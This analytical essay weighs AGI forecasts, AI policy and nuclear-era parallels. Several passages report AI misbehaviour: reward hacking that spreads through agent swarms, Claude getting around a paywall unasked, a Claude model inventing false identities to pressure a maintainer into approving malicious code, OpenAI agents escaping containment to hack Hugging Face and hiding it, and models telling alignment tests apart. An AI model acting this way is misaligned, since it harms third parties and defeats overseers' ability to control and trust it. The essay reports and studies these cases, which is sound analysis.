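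The team now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow progress. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, which would be within the range of dates Vinge gave in 1993.

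Several methods lie behind the main forecast.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the team's own model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

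The dates agree fairly well, but the methods are not independent. They rely heavily on METR's estimate and on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in those would shift several dates in the table. The February date also gets later when the team requires its model to match the smaller speed-up of May 2026.

The team's own model did badly. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November below 4%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The team has possible explanations for the mistake but no firm conclusion, and it published in a hurry, warning that there might be errors.

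METR's estimate supports *AI 2027*'s specific and unusual prediction that AI would be noticeably speeding up AI research by late 2026. A story based only on Vinge's novels would have gotten this roughly right only by luck. But the match depends on METR's 80% figure, which was a guess. It also covers only the early part of the plot, so it is not evidence about whether the AI in the later part would have aims its developers did not intend.

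### A new proof and a long task

Farrell and Shalizi write that language models produce texts that "loosely approximate human reasoning". They also doubt that such models can handle anything really new.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude and had guided the approach, but wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." Generations of mathematicians had wanted this result more than any other, Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's maintainers certified it as correct the next day.

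This proof was not in any earlier text. Claude may have found it by recombining known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too. If recombining human writing can settle a question that no one had been able to answer since 1859, then calling a model a summary of human writing puts no obvious limit on what it can discover.

The proof is weaker evidence about the shopkeeper on the island. A computer can check an answer in mathematics, so a model can fail thousands of times in private and needs to succeed only once. Developers can also reward it for each success during training. An agency summarising public comments has no program that can identify which unusual letter matters, and it has to get each consultation right the first time. Farrell and Shalizi's doubt about novelty therefore still applies, but only where nobody can easily check the answer.

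Their doubt about long reasoning comes from Hägele and colleagues (2026), whose paper *The Hot Mess of AI* divides a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the part that repeats each time the model tries the same task, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share due to variance:

incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Hägele and colleagues found that models' failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted, and that using bigger models did not reliably fix this. They concluded that future AI might more often cause something like industrial accidents than steadily pursue a wrong goal.

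Farrell and Shalizi take this as a limit on what the models can do. But incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and it doesn't measure how large the total error is. Suppose an old model has a squared bias of 6 and a variance of 4, so its total error is 10 and its incoherence is 40%. A new model with a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5 has an incoherence of 75%, but its total error is 2, a fifth of the old model's.

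The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network. The task required a long series of steps and some original research. Both models succeeded without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded.

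The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup mistake gave them more access at the start than intended. Still, a system that lost track of its task whenever it worked for long could not have succeeded every time. The result does not contradict Hägele and colleagues, who studied how models fail, but it does count against using their finding to reassure people about what models can do. A break-in can harm a company even if the system responsible has no stable goals.

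### More code, not much more software

The evidence from ordinary workplaces better supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied programmers who used AI. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), coding activity rose by as much as 180%, but software releases rose by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

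Suppose, for example, that a software release takes 100 hours of work, with 35 spent writing code and 65 spent deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 12.5 hours and the whole release takes 77.5, so the team can put out about 29% more releases in the same time. Even if AI did the coding instantly, the team could put out only about 54% more.

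Some of the extra code may also be worse. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed their projects' automated tests. Agents have improved since then, but code can still pass tests without being useful, which is a problem for any estimate based on tests, including METR's own estimate of Anthropic's progress.

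Bottlenecks absorb much of AI's help at both software firms and AI laboratories. In Cotra's calculation, researchers who work ten times as fast only double the pace of progress. A 30% increase in the number of apps, with little increase in downloads, is a modest change, but doubling the rate at which AI improves is a large one because it affects every later use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor can be right that bottlenecks absorb most of the gain and still underestimate the effect of the rest.

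### Agents that learn to cheat from each other

In November 2026, Vaid published *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, which reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing what the person who set it wanted, for example by tampering with a test instead of fixing the program. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they continued to cheat on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

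This is misalignment, but testing one agent at a time would have missed most of it, because each agent's behaviour depended on what its neighbours did and what the system allowed. Farrell and Shalizi's officials who manipulate growth figures are in much the same position. However, the obvious institutional remedy, rejecting the cheat, worked poorly, because other agents were still likely to copy a teammate's cheat after the system had rejected it. A human clerk who saw a colleague caught would probably be deterred, so experience with bureaucracies is only a partial guide to groups of AI agents.

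Vaid's experiments don't show how often agents cheat in real use. There are some reports of misbehaviour outside such experiments, including two from Anthropic itself that Bot Mutiny's related reports describe. During an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia, although nobody had asked it to. Anthropic said Claude had not reached any individual voter's records. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a Claude model invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm from the test. Neither incident resembles a robot uprising, but in both the system seems to have pursued a task by means its developers would have forbidden, which is hard to reconcile with comparing AI to a library catalogue.

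It is also getting harder to find out how models behave when they don't expect a test. Girit, Hariharan and Shor, writing in METR's *Notes*, looked at 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake. A safety test is a coarse-graining in Farrell and Shalizi's sense, because it reduces a model's conduct to a score. Like a provincial growth figure, that score loses its value if those being judged can tell what is being measured.

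### What the record does to each framing

In November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan tried to accept both fast progress in AI and slow change in society. They don't assume that automating AI research would lead to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks whose results people can verify and how well it performs on open-ended ones. They regard society's resilience as the most neglected defence.

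This position fits the record better than any of the three framings in its original form. The Riemann hypothesis, the simulated network and Anthropic's test scores all involve work where success is easy to check. But the position depends on AI continuing to lag at open-ended work. Much of AI research is also easy to check, because researchers can measure whether a new training method lowers the loss. If AI automates that research, it might find ways to learn open-ended work too, which would weaken the brake that Kapoor and colleagues rely on.

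The normal-technology framing is still right in its strongest point, that AI can do much more work without people getting much more of what they want. Its expectation that outside obstacles would also slow the development of powerful AI looks weaker, since METR found no obvious obstacles at Anthropic. It is too early to tell whether the largest social effects will take decades, as they did with electricity.

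There is now evidence that AI helps to build better AI, which supports the singularity framing much more strongly than a resemblance to Vinge does. This evidence arrived sooner than most forecasters who use that framing expected. It is still unknown whether this feedback loop will sustain itself. The incidents of cheating and deception make loss of control more credible, but in these cases the systems were taking shortcuts on tasks people had set. Nobody has shown a model working towards a secret aim of its own across many tasks, as the AI in *AI 2027* does to take power.

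Farrell and Shalizi's framing helps identify what matters in Vaid's networks and in the gaming of safety tests. Their remarks on what language models can't do look less accurate now than they did in May, at least where someone can check the answers. Their main argument, though, was about offices, and proofs and break-ins provide little evidence for or against it. To test it, researchers would need to follow an agency for a few years after it adopted a model and record which facts stopped reaching the people in charge.

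## How visions of AGI enter AI policy

Governments began writing expectations of very powerful AI into policy before they had much evidence about it. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report on any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Officials chose the threshold with future systems in mind, on the theory that more computing power makes a model more capable and a more capable model is more dangerous.

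Sheila Jasanoff's work on sociotechnical imaginaries helps to explain how a theory like this can outlast the people who believed it. Jasanoff, who studies how science and politics affect each other, defined these imaginaries in 2015 as visions that are "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed" (quoted in Oldenburg and Papyshev, *The Stories We Govern By*, 2025). Many people have to share the vision, leaders have to act it out in speeches and at summits, and institutions have to keep it going after the enthusiasts leave. Jasanoff had desirable futures in mind, but Oldenburg and Papyshev apply the idea to feared ones too.

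A legal threshold helps keep a vision of AGI going. Companies hire people to count calculations, an agency hires people to read the reports, and both groups plan next year's work around the same number. They can do this without discussing whether more computing means more danger. Government spending has a similar effect. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a comparison of national AI strategies by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Governments that have spent money and made promises based on that expectation then need to show returns and progress.

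Biden's order did not last long enough to have much of this effect, because President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Britain's equivalent, a taskforce on the most advanced models, lasted longer and grew into the AI Security Institute, which later observed two OpenAI models break into its simulated company network. Unlike a number in an executive order, an agency created because of an expectation can be used to test that expectation.

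### What would count as evidence

Most decisions have several causes, so a vision of AGI that appears alongside a decision did not necessarily cause it. The details of the decision can help identify its causes. Suppose a minister dismisses 1,000 government translators. A minister who only wanted to save money would cut the most expensive jobs or those with the weakest unions. One who believed that AI would soon translate everything would buy the software first, start the cuts with translators and leave the border guards alone. One who was reacting to a leaked document would act within weeks of the leak.

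The contents and timing of a decision can therefore help show whether a vision, an interest or an event led to it. Private documents from before the decision are better evidence, since politicians tend to give whatever reasons sound best in public speeches. It also helps to compare the minister with another who had the same budget but no faith in AI, and see whether their cuts differed.

### Two studies of AI visions

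Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. They chose a 2025 statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", and the 2022 research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harms. They looked at the future each text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much choice people still have.

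MIRI wants an international "off switch" for developing superintelligence. Andreessen wants free markets and faster growth. DAIR wants the communities that a technology affects to help design it and be able to refuse it. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three treat the future as fixed unless people follow their advice. Oldenburg and Papyshev see the same habit in government policy, for example in the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems into risk categories in advance as though a system were equally dangerous wherever people used it.

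"Fixed unless people act" is a weak kind of determinism, though. A doctor who warns that an infection will spread without antibiotics is not a fatalist. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find determinism in the policies of Brazil, Russia and China, so it can't explain why these governments' policies differ. The MIRI text appeared two years after Biden's order, so it could not have influenced the order, although the ideas in the text are much older.

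Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Their study shows that policies resemble manifestos, but the case of Lem's neglected treatise suggests that resemblance proves little about influence. They propose recording the harm AI does, trying out rules on a small scale and revising them. They acknowledge the objection that nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that allows no second chance.

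Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that AGI is well suited to "deep hype", the promise to transform civilisation at some indefinite time. Ordinary hype fades when a product disappoints its buyers, but no single disappointment can end deep hype, so investors keep paying. AGI suits this kind of hype because people disagree about what it is, what it would do, when it will come and how it would make money. In September 2024, for instance, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean 2030 (two thousand days) or 2038 (five thousand). OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition of AGI that depended on profits of at least $100 billion, which is easier to check but doesn't measure intelligence.

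Belsunces Gonçalves identifies nine kinds of uncertainty in statements by leaders of the AGI industry, but does not explain how he chose the statements. He asserts that deep hype displaces concerns such as biased algorithms and lost jobs, but does not measure how much attention those concerns received before or after. He also dates the open letter calling for a pause in AI development to six days after Altman's Senate testimony of 16 May 2023, but it came out in March. The mistake matters because his argument is about how such events set off a wave of alarm. His claim that AGI's promises are nearly impossible to verify is also less convincing now that METR has spent eleven weeks at Anthropic checking one of them.

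### The government cuts of 2025

In 2025 Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) set out to shrink the federal bureaucracy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi report that shortly after the 2024 election, one of them asked a "DOGE-adjacent individual" whether dismissing large numbers of experts would harm national security. The person replied that it didn't matter, because AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to get rid of most of those jobs anyway.

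This is evidence that someone close to the project expected AGI and drew a practical conclusion from it. But the person is anonymous, and Farrell and Shalizi do not say whether that person had any say in the cuts. They also quote published work. Hammond, one of Bullock's co-authors, wrote enthusiastically about "DOGEmaxing", in which software would "eat the state". Dean Ball, who later became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, predicted that managers would be able to say "jump" and have millions of AI agents ask how high. He linked this to the theory of the unitary executive, which gives the president complete control of the executive branch.

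That theory is much older than chatbots, and its supporters wanted obedient agencies whether or not AI could provide them. The pattern of the cuts isn't clear evidence of planning for AGI either. The first mass dismissals, in February 2025, mainly hit probationary employees, who had few legal protections, regardless of their work. Someone planning for AGI would have started with the jobs that software could soon do. But DOGE used language models for many tasks, often very badly according to Farrell and Shalizi, so its staff evidently had high hopes for AI.

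Perhaps the expectation of AGI made some people less worried about losing expertise, while law and politics determined who lost their jobs. Farrell and Shalizi concede that the cuts had "many overlapping causes", and their evidence doesn't support a stronger conclusion. To support one, a historian would need messages in which the officials who made the decisions discussed what AI was about to replace.

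### President Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

A film may have added to President Biden's concerns about AI. One weekend in 2023, he watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, in which a rogue AI sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, watched it with him and told the Associated Press that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about."

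Reed's remark leaves open whether Biden was already worried. Reed also said Biden was alarmed by fake pictures of himself and by software that clones voices, both of which already existed. The White House had announced in July, the month the film opened, that it was preparing an executive order. The finished order also covered discrimination and lost jobs, which have nothing to do with the plot. The film may have made Biden more eager to sign, but nobody has shown that it changed any provision. Comparing drafts from before and after that weekend would be a fair test of whether it did.

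### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would make it a crime to build superintelligence. Press reports, such as Cappelletti's (2026) *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described a ban on AI that exceeds human ability. Sanders and Casar's own summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, sets a lower threshold, including systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

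The ban therefore covers AGI as well as superintelligence. "A broad range" is also a lower threshold than "nearly everything". A prosecutor could argue that existing models already qualify, citing the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude and Lean's maintainers certified. A company could reply that models still need help with messy, open-ended work. A person who guessed wrong about the boundary could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

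The definition also covers any AI able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". This wording does not require the AI to have aims of its own, so a system that could run a coup for a general would count as superintelligent even if it did exactly what the general asked. The term comes from the singularity framing, but this part of the definition also addresses a fear that Bullock and colleagues share, that AI could let very few people control a government.

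A vision, an event and an interest seem to have contributed to the bill. When Sanders announced it on 3 September, he cited an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. It adds that the agents acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it.

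Sanders also had elections in mind. Wu (2026) quotes him in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* as saying, "Candidates have got to start talking about it now." In their press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the sponsors promised to stop "AI oligarchs". Sanders had been campaigning against oligarchs for years.

But Sanders had taken up the idea by March. A draft of an earlier bill of his (U.S. Senate, 2026) quotes a call by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The September bill would create a cabinet-level agency whose duties include removing a model's ability to resist shutdown and supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. Sanders would have had little reason to propose that if he cared only about the Hugging Face attack or about billionaires.

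The vision clearly influenced this proposal, and the attack may have affected its timing. But the proposal has not yet produced an agency or a budget. Cappelletti notes that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules.

### Whether present harms lose out

The earlier bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes an AI safety law. Its findings open with warnings of catastrophe, but the fear of extinction is an extra reason for measures Sanders already wanted. The safety law would also have to protect "the health and well-being of working families, our privacy and civil rights", according to *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Sanders also wanted to prevent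 data centres from raising electricity prices and to share the economic gains of AI with ordinary Americans, according to PC Gamer's *Senator Bernie Sanders announces bill to pause US data center construction*.

A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, begins with everyday harms. It first sets a duty of care for companies that develop chatbots, then a requirement to report AI's effects on jobs. Its full name, "The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos Across American Industry Act", is built to spell "TRUMP AMERICA AI".

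These bills give no sign that loss of control has displaced other subjects in Congress. But a senator can easily add a paragraph to a bill and so express concern about everything, as participants could when they rated AI's dangers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, whereas committee time, inspectors and money are limited.

Laws and orders that took effect are better evidence than counts of topics, because a company can ignore an expression of concern but not a duty to report. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay published in *Noema* in December 2025, O'Sullivan argues that Biden's order mentioned civil rights, labour and discrimination but put its most forceful obligations on the developers of very large models. He adds that Britain's taskforce concentrated on extreme, hypothetical risks.

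The EU's AI Act fits O'Sullivan's argument less well. He objects that it devotes a section to the future risks of the most general models, but grants that it also tries to regulate present harms. California is a clearer counterexample. Swoboda and colleagues point out that its governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one that dealt with catastrophic risks. Newsom said the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and that its focus on the biggest models overlooked dangers from smaller ones.

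### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

O'Sullivan thinks the emphasis on future danger suits AI companies. Executives who warn of a catastrophe can present themselves as the only people able to prevent it, then ask for vast investment and light regulation. Each company can justify hurrying by pointing to a less careful rival. Talk of the end of the world also makes other problems look small, such as those of a warehouse worker whose movements an algorithm tracks all day, or of the moderators who view videos of child abuse so that AI can learn to filter them. O'Sullivan expects investors to keep the profits if the promised breakthroughs come, and the public to pay for much of the wasted infrastructure if they don't.

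In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026), Philip Ball also blames the press. He describes how Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, set off a political panic by leaving Anthropic and accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Another Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. When Hinton called that figure "not unreasonable" on the BBC's *Newsnight*, the presenter replied, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball complains that hardly anyone asked where such claims came from, because journalists assume the people who build AI know best.

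He is right that building a model doesn't make someone an expert on how societies cope with disasters. But he says the real answer to the warnings lies in their framing rather than the numbers, and a flaw in the framing would not show whether 10% is too high. Self-interest is also a poor explanation for some of the warnings. Coxon gave up a job, and Hinton left Google to speak freely. Cappelletti reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the Sanders bill, which would outlaw much of what their employers are trying to build.

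The charge that warnings about AI are a way of avoiding regulation is more plausible for executives, but it is hard to test. We would expect executives with that motive to oppose regulation, but by September 2026 Altman, Amodei and Musk were at odds with Trump because he was resisting calls for more government oversight. Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act.

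A cynic can explain support for regulation too, since rules often favour big companies. A compliance cost of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but all the revenue of one that takes in $20 million. Since cynicism can explain both support for regulation and opposition to it, one sharper test is whether executives accept rules that would slow their own company as much as its rivals.

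Critics claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They say it attracts investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, shifts public discussion to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for it. Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each of these effects happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it drew attention away from present harms.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as people talked more about extinction, but the recent release of ChatGPT could easily have caused both. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries too, but tobacco and energy companies usually did so by playing down the dangers of their products. In 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using contracts to stop employees from telling regulators about safety risks. If the accusation is true, the company probably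 did not think that frightening people was good for business.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the causal claims are largely unsupported, but they don't show that those claims are false. They chose their examples much as the critics chose theirs, and one author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. They also admit that some distraction is possible. For example, a regulator could make companies remove biased material from their training data, which might do nothing to prevent loss of control. To find out how often present harms get less attention as a result of concern about loss of control, someone would need to check whether government spending on present harms fell as spending on loss of control rose.

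### Calling a danger science fiction or a hoax

People can also have an interest in dismissing a danger. Oldenburg and Papyshev note that Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies, associates critics of AI with Frankenstein and the *Terminator* in his manifesto. He also calls slowing AI down "a form of murder" because future AI might prevent deaths. That argument depends as much on machines nobody has built as the warnings do. Nick Clegg, a former British deputy prime minister, ran global affairs at Meta when he expressed scepticism about futuristic predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. He may have been right, but Meta was developing the kind of models that new rules would cover.

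On 14 September 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. Later that month, he recommended the term "super intelligence" to the United Nations, adopting the language of the singularity framing while rejecting the warning that usually comes with it. A hoax requires someone who knows that the story is false. Some executives may exaggerate the danger to raise money, but Turing and Good gave much the same warning decades before AI companies existed.

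## Nuclear energy and genetic engineering

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who expected industrial power from atoms was talking "moonshine". Twelve years later, American atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. H. G. Wells had described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel, so a sceptic in the 1930s could easily have dismissed them as science fiction. We don't yet know how the warnings about AI will turn out, but we can compare the stories about nuclear energy and genetic engineering with what happened.

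### A novel and a secret patent

In Wells's *The World Set Free*, scientists learn to release the energy in atoms, industry adopts it, and in 1956 a world war fought with atomic bombs destroys the major cities. The survivors set up a world government. Wells took much of the physics from a popular book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, which he acknowledged in his dedication. He was partly wrong about the bombs, which keep exploding for weeks in the novel.

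Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read the novel in Berlin in 1932. It impressed him, as Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences*, but he did not ask himself whether such things could happen. He began to wonder a year later in London, when he read about Rutherford's speech in a newspaper. While crossing a street, he saw how it might be done. If a neutron split an atom and the atom released two neutrons, those could split two more atoms, and the number would double at every step. After 81 steps the reaction would have split this many atoms:

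1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁸⁰ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴

That is nearly a kilogram of uranium. But the number doubles only if every neutron hits an atom and splits it. In a small lump many neutrons escape, and if each split atom leads to 0.9 more on average, the reaction dies out. In a large enough lump the average rises above 1 and the reaction grows. Szilard described this minimum size, called the critical mass, in a 1934 patent application. An intelligence explosion would have to pass a similar threshold.

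Szilard then assigned his patent to the British Admiralty, which was the only way to keep it secret. He wanted it kept secret because he knew what a chain reaction would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H. G. Wells". He names the book and connects it to his decision. Nobody has established such a connection between *Mission: Impossible* and a decision by President Biden.

Szilard was recalling events from nearly thirty years earlier, though. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to 12 September 1933, while the BBC's *A Point of View* put it in October and noted that he had told two versions of the story. In one of his typed drafts, *England 1933-1938*, he thought of bombs at the same moment as the chain reaction, and he gave the novel's date as 1933. The patent remained unpublished until 1949, which confirms the secrecy, but his reason for it depends on his memory.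 Anderson, a physicist who worked with him in 1939, called reading Wells the "simple, albeit incomplete" answer to what had prepared Szilard to think of the chain reaction.

Szilard learned from the novel what a chain reaction could do to the world, but not how to make one. At first he suspected beryllium, because a published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. He could not raise £2,000 to test the elements one by one, and the physicist Patrick Blackett told him that he might have better luck in Russia. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. A few weeks later he learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb neutrons. Wells's predictions suddenly seemed real to him, and he cancelled the withdrawal.

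### A 10% chance

Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about uranium so that German scientists would not learn from them. His colleague Isidor Rabi passed this on to Enrico Fermi, who had thought of a chain reaction independently, and Fermi said "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, Fermi said the possibility of a chain reaction was remote, perhaps 10%. Rabi answered that 10% isn't remote if it means that we may die of it.

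Szilard thought that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down something that would probably not happen, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that it would happen and taking precautions. People who argue about whether a 10% chance of extinction from AI is alarming have much the same disagreement. No one has thought of a quick experiment that would show whether AI will escape control, but Szilard could test his guess. He borrowed $2,000 and rented a gram of radium, and in one afternoon in March 1939 he and Walter Zinn found that splitting uranium released neutrons.

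The attempt at secrecy soon failed. Fermi disagreed with it but went along with the majority until a French team published the same finding. Szilard still wanted to delay publication. The head of the physics department decided to publish, partly because Rabi believed that the news had already reached Illinois. In fact, Szilard had told a friend there, who had promised to keep it secret.

Szilard's fear of atomic weapons then led him to help create them. He and Eugene Wigner worried that Germany might buy uranium from the Belgian Congo, so they went to see Albert Einstein, who knew the Belgian queen. Their visits led to Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt and, in time, to the American bomb project. When the first reactor worked in December 1942, Szilard told Fermi that the day would go down as a black day in the history of mankind. In a recording on the American Institute of Physics website,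 he again credits Wells with making him aware of the danger, but says that he feared a German bomb: "We had no choice, or we thought we had no choice."

The atomic bomb was as terrible as Wells had imagined, but Germany never came close to building one and was much further behind than Szilard feared. His mistake is a good reason to ask anyone who repeats Vinge's argument about competition how close the rival actually is.

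Historians remember this case partly because the warning came true. Wells also wrote about Martian invaders, a time machine and an invisible man, none of which has become real. In the same year that Szilard read *The World Set Free*, he told a friend that only atomic energy could take people out of the solar system, which no one has yet left. One success therefore can't tell us how often fictional dangers turn out to be real, but it does show that a danger can be real even if an expert first met it in a novel. Szilard got the idea of atomic energy from Wells, who got it from the chemist Soddy, and whether atoms contained that energy didn't depend on how the idea reached Szilard.

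### Containing the atom or developing the country

Governments that had reactors to regulate disagreed about the main danger. In *Containing the Atom*, Jasanoff and Kim (2009) compared the United States with South Korea. They introduced the idea of a sociotechnical imaginary and found a different one in each country. American officials pictured nuclear power as a technology that might escape control, and presented the government as the responsible regulator that would contain it. South Korean leaders pictured "atoms for development", and thought a country without reactors risked staying poor and dependent.

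According to Jasanoff and Kim, these visions led the two countries to respond very differently to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. American companies ordered no new reactors for about thirty years, while South Korea kept building them. In 2001 South Korea raised its limit on liability for a nuclear accident to 50 billion won, or about $39 million at the time. The American total was about $10 billion, roughly 260 times as much, although the American economy was only about 20 times as large.

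Ideas are not the only possible explanation. South Korea had little fuel of its own, and until the late 1980s it had authoritarian governments that could ignore protesters. American companies were already cancelling reactors because of their cost. A comparison of two countries can't separate these causes. Jasanoff and Kim also left popular culture out of their study, so it is evidence about the stories governments tell, not about the effect of novels and films.

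The American vision also had gaps. After the accident at Three Mile Island, people who lived nearby argued that restarting the plant's undamaged reactor would harm their mental health. In a 1983 case that Jasanoff and Kim cite, the Supreme Court ruled that regulators did not have to consider this. The regulators' job was to contain radiation, and residents' dread of another accident fell outside it.

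### *The Day After*

In November 1983 the ABC network showed *The Day After*, a drama about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million Americans watched it. An ABC executive had the idea for the drama after seeing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power station. The thriller had opened two weeks before the accident at Three Mile Island.

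Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties for the film, which they expected to bring them recruits. Conservatives expected it to cause hysteria. One of President Reagan's defence officials had said that people could survive a nuclear war by digging holes and covering them with doors and earth, if there were enough shovels. The film's director boasted that ABC was spending millions of dollars to call Reagan a liar.

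For *Before and After The Day After*, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986) telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening of the film's broadcast, some before it and some after. The film did not change people's views of weapons or nuclear war. The one surprise was a rally-round-the-flag effect that helped Reagan. As many as eight in ten Americans had supported a nuclear freeze in 1982, so the campaigners may have had few people left to persuade. Overpeck adds that hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

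Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, found larger effects because they asked about more than policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents had nuclear war more on their minds, thought they had less chance of surviving one, had less wish to survive it, and felt less able to help prevent it. Yet they were also more likely to say they intended to do something against nuclear war, especially if they had watched the film.

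Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched it. Schofield and Pavelchak concluded that the publicity had contributed, and other news that month could have too. Intending to protest is also much easier than protesting. Still, the two sets of results are compatible, because a story can make a danger feel closer without changing what people want their government to do about it. A poll about policy would miss most of such a story's effect.

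Reagan had seen the film early, at Camp David, and Reagan (1983) wrote in a *Diary Entry* for 10 October that it was powerful and "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and prevent nuclear war, which was already his policy. In another *Diary Entry* (1983), for 18 November, he called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to "take it over" by saying it showed why his government should carry on as before.

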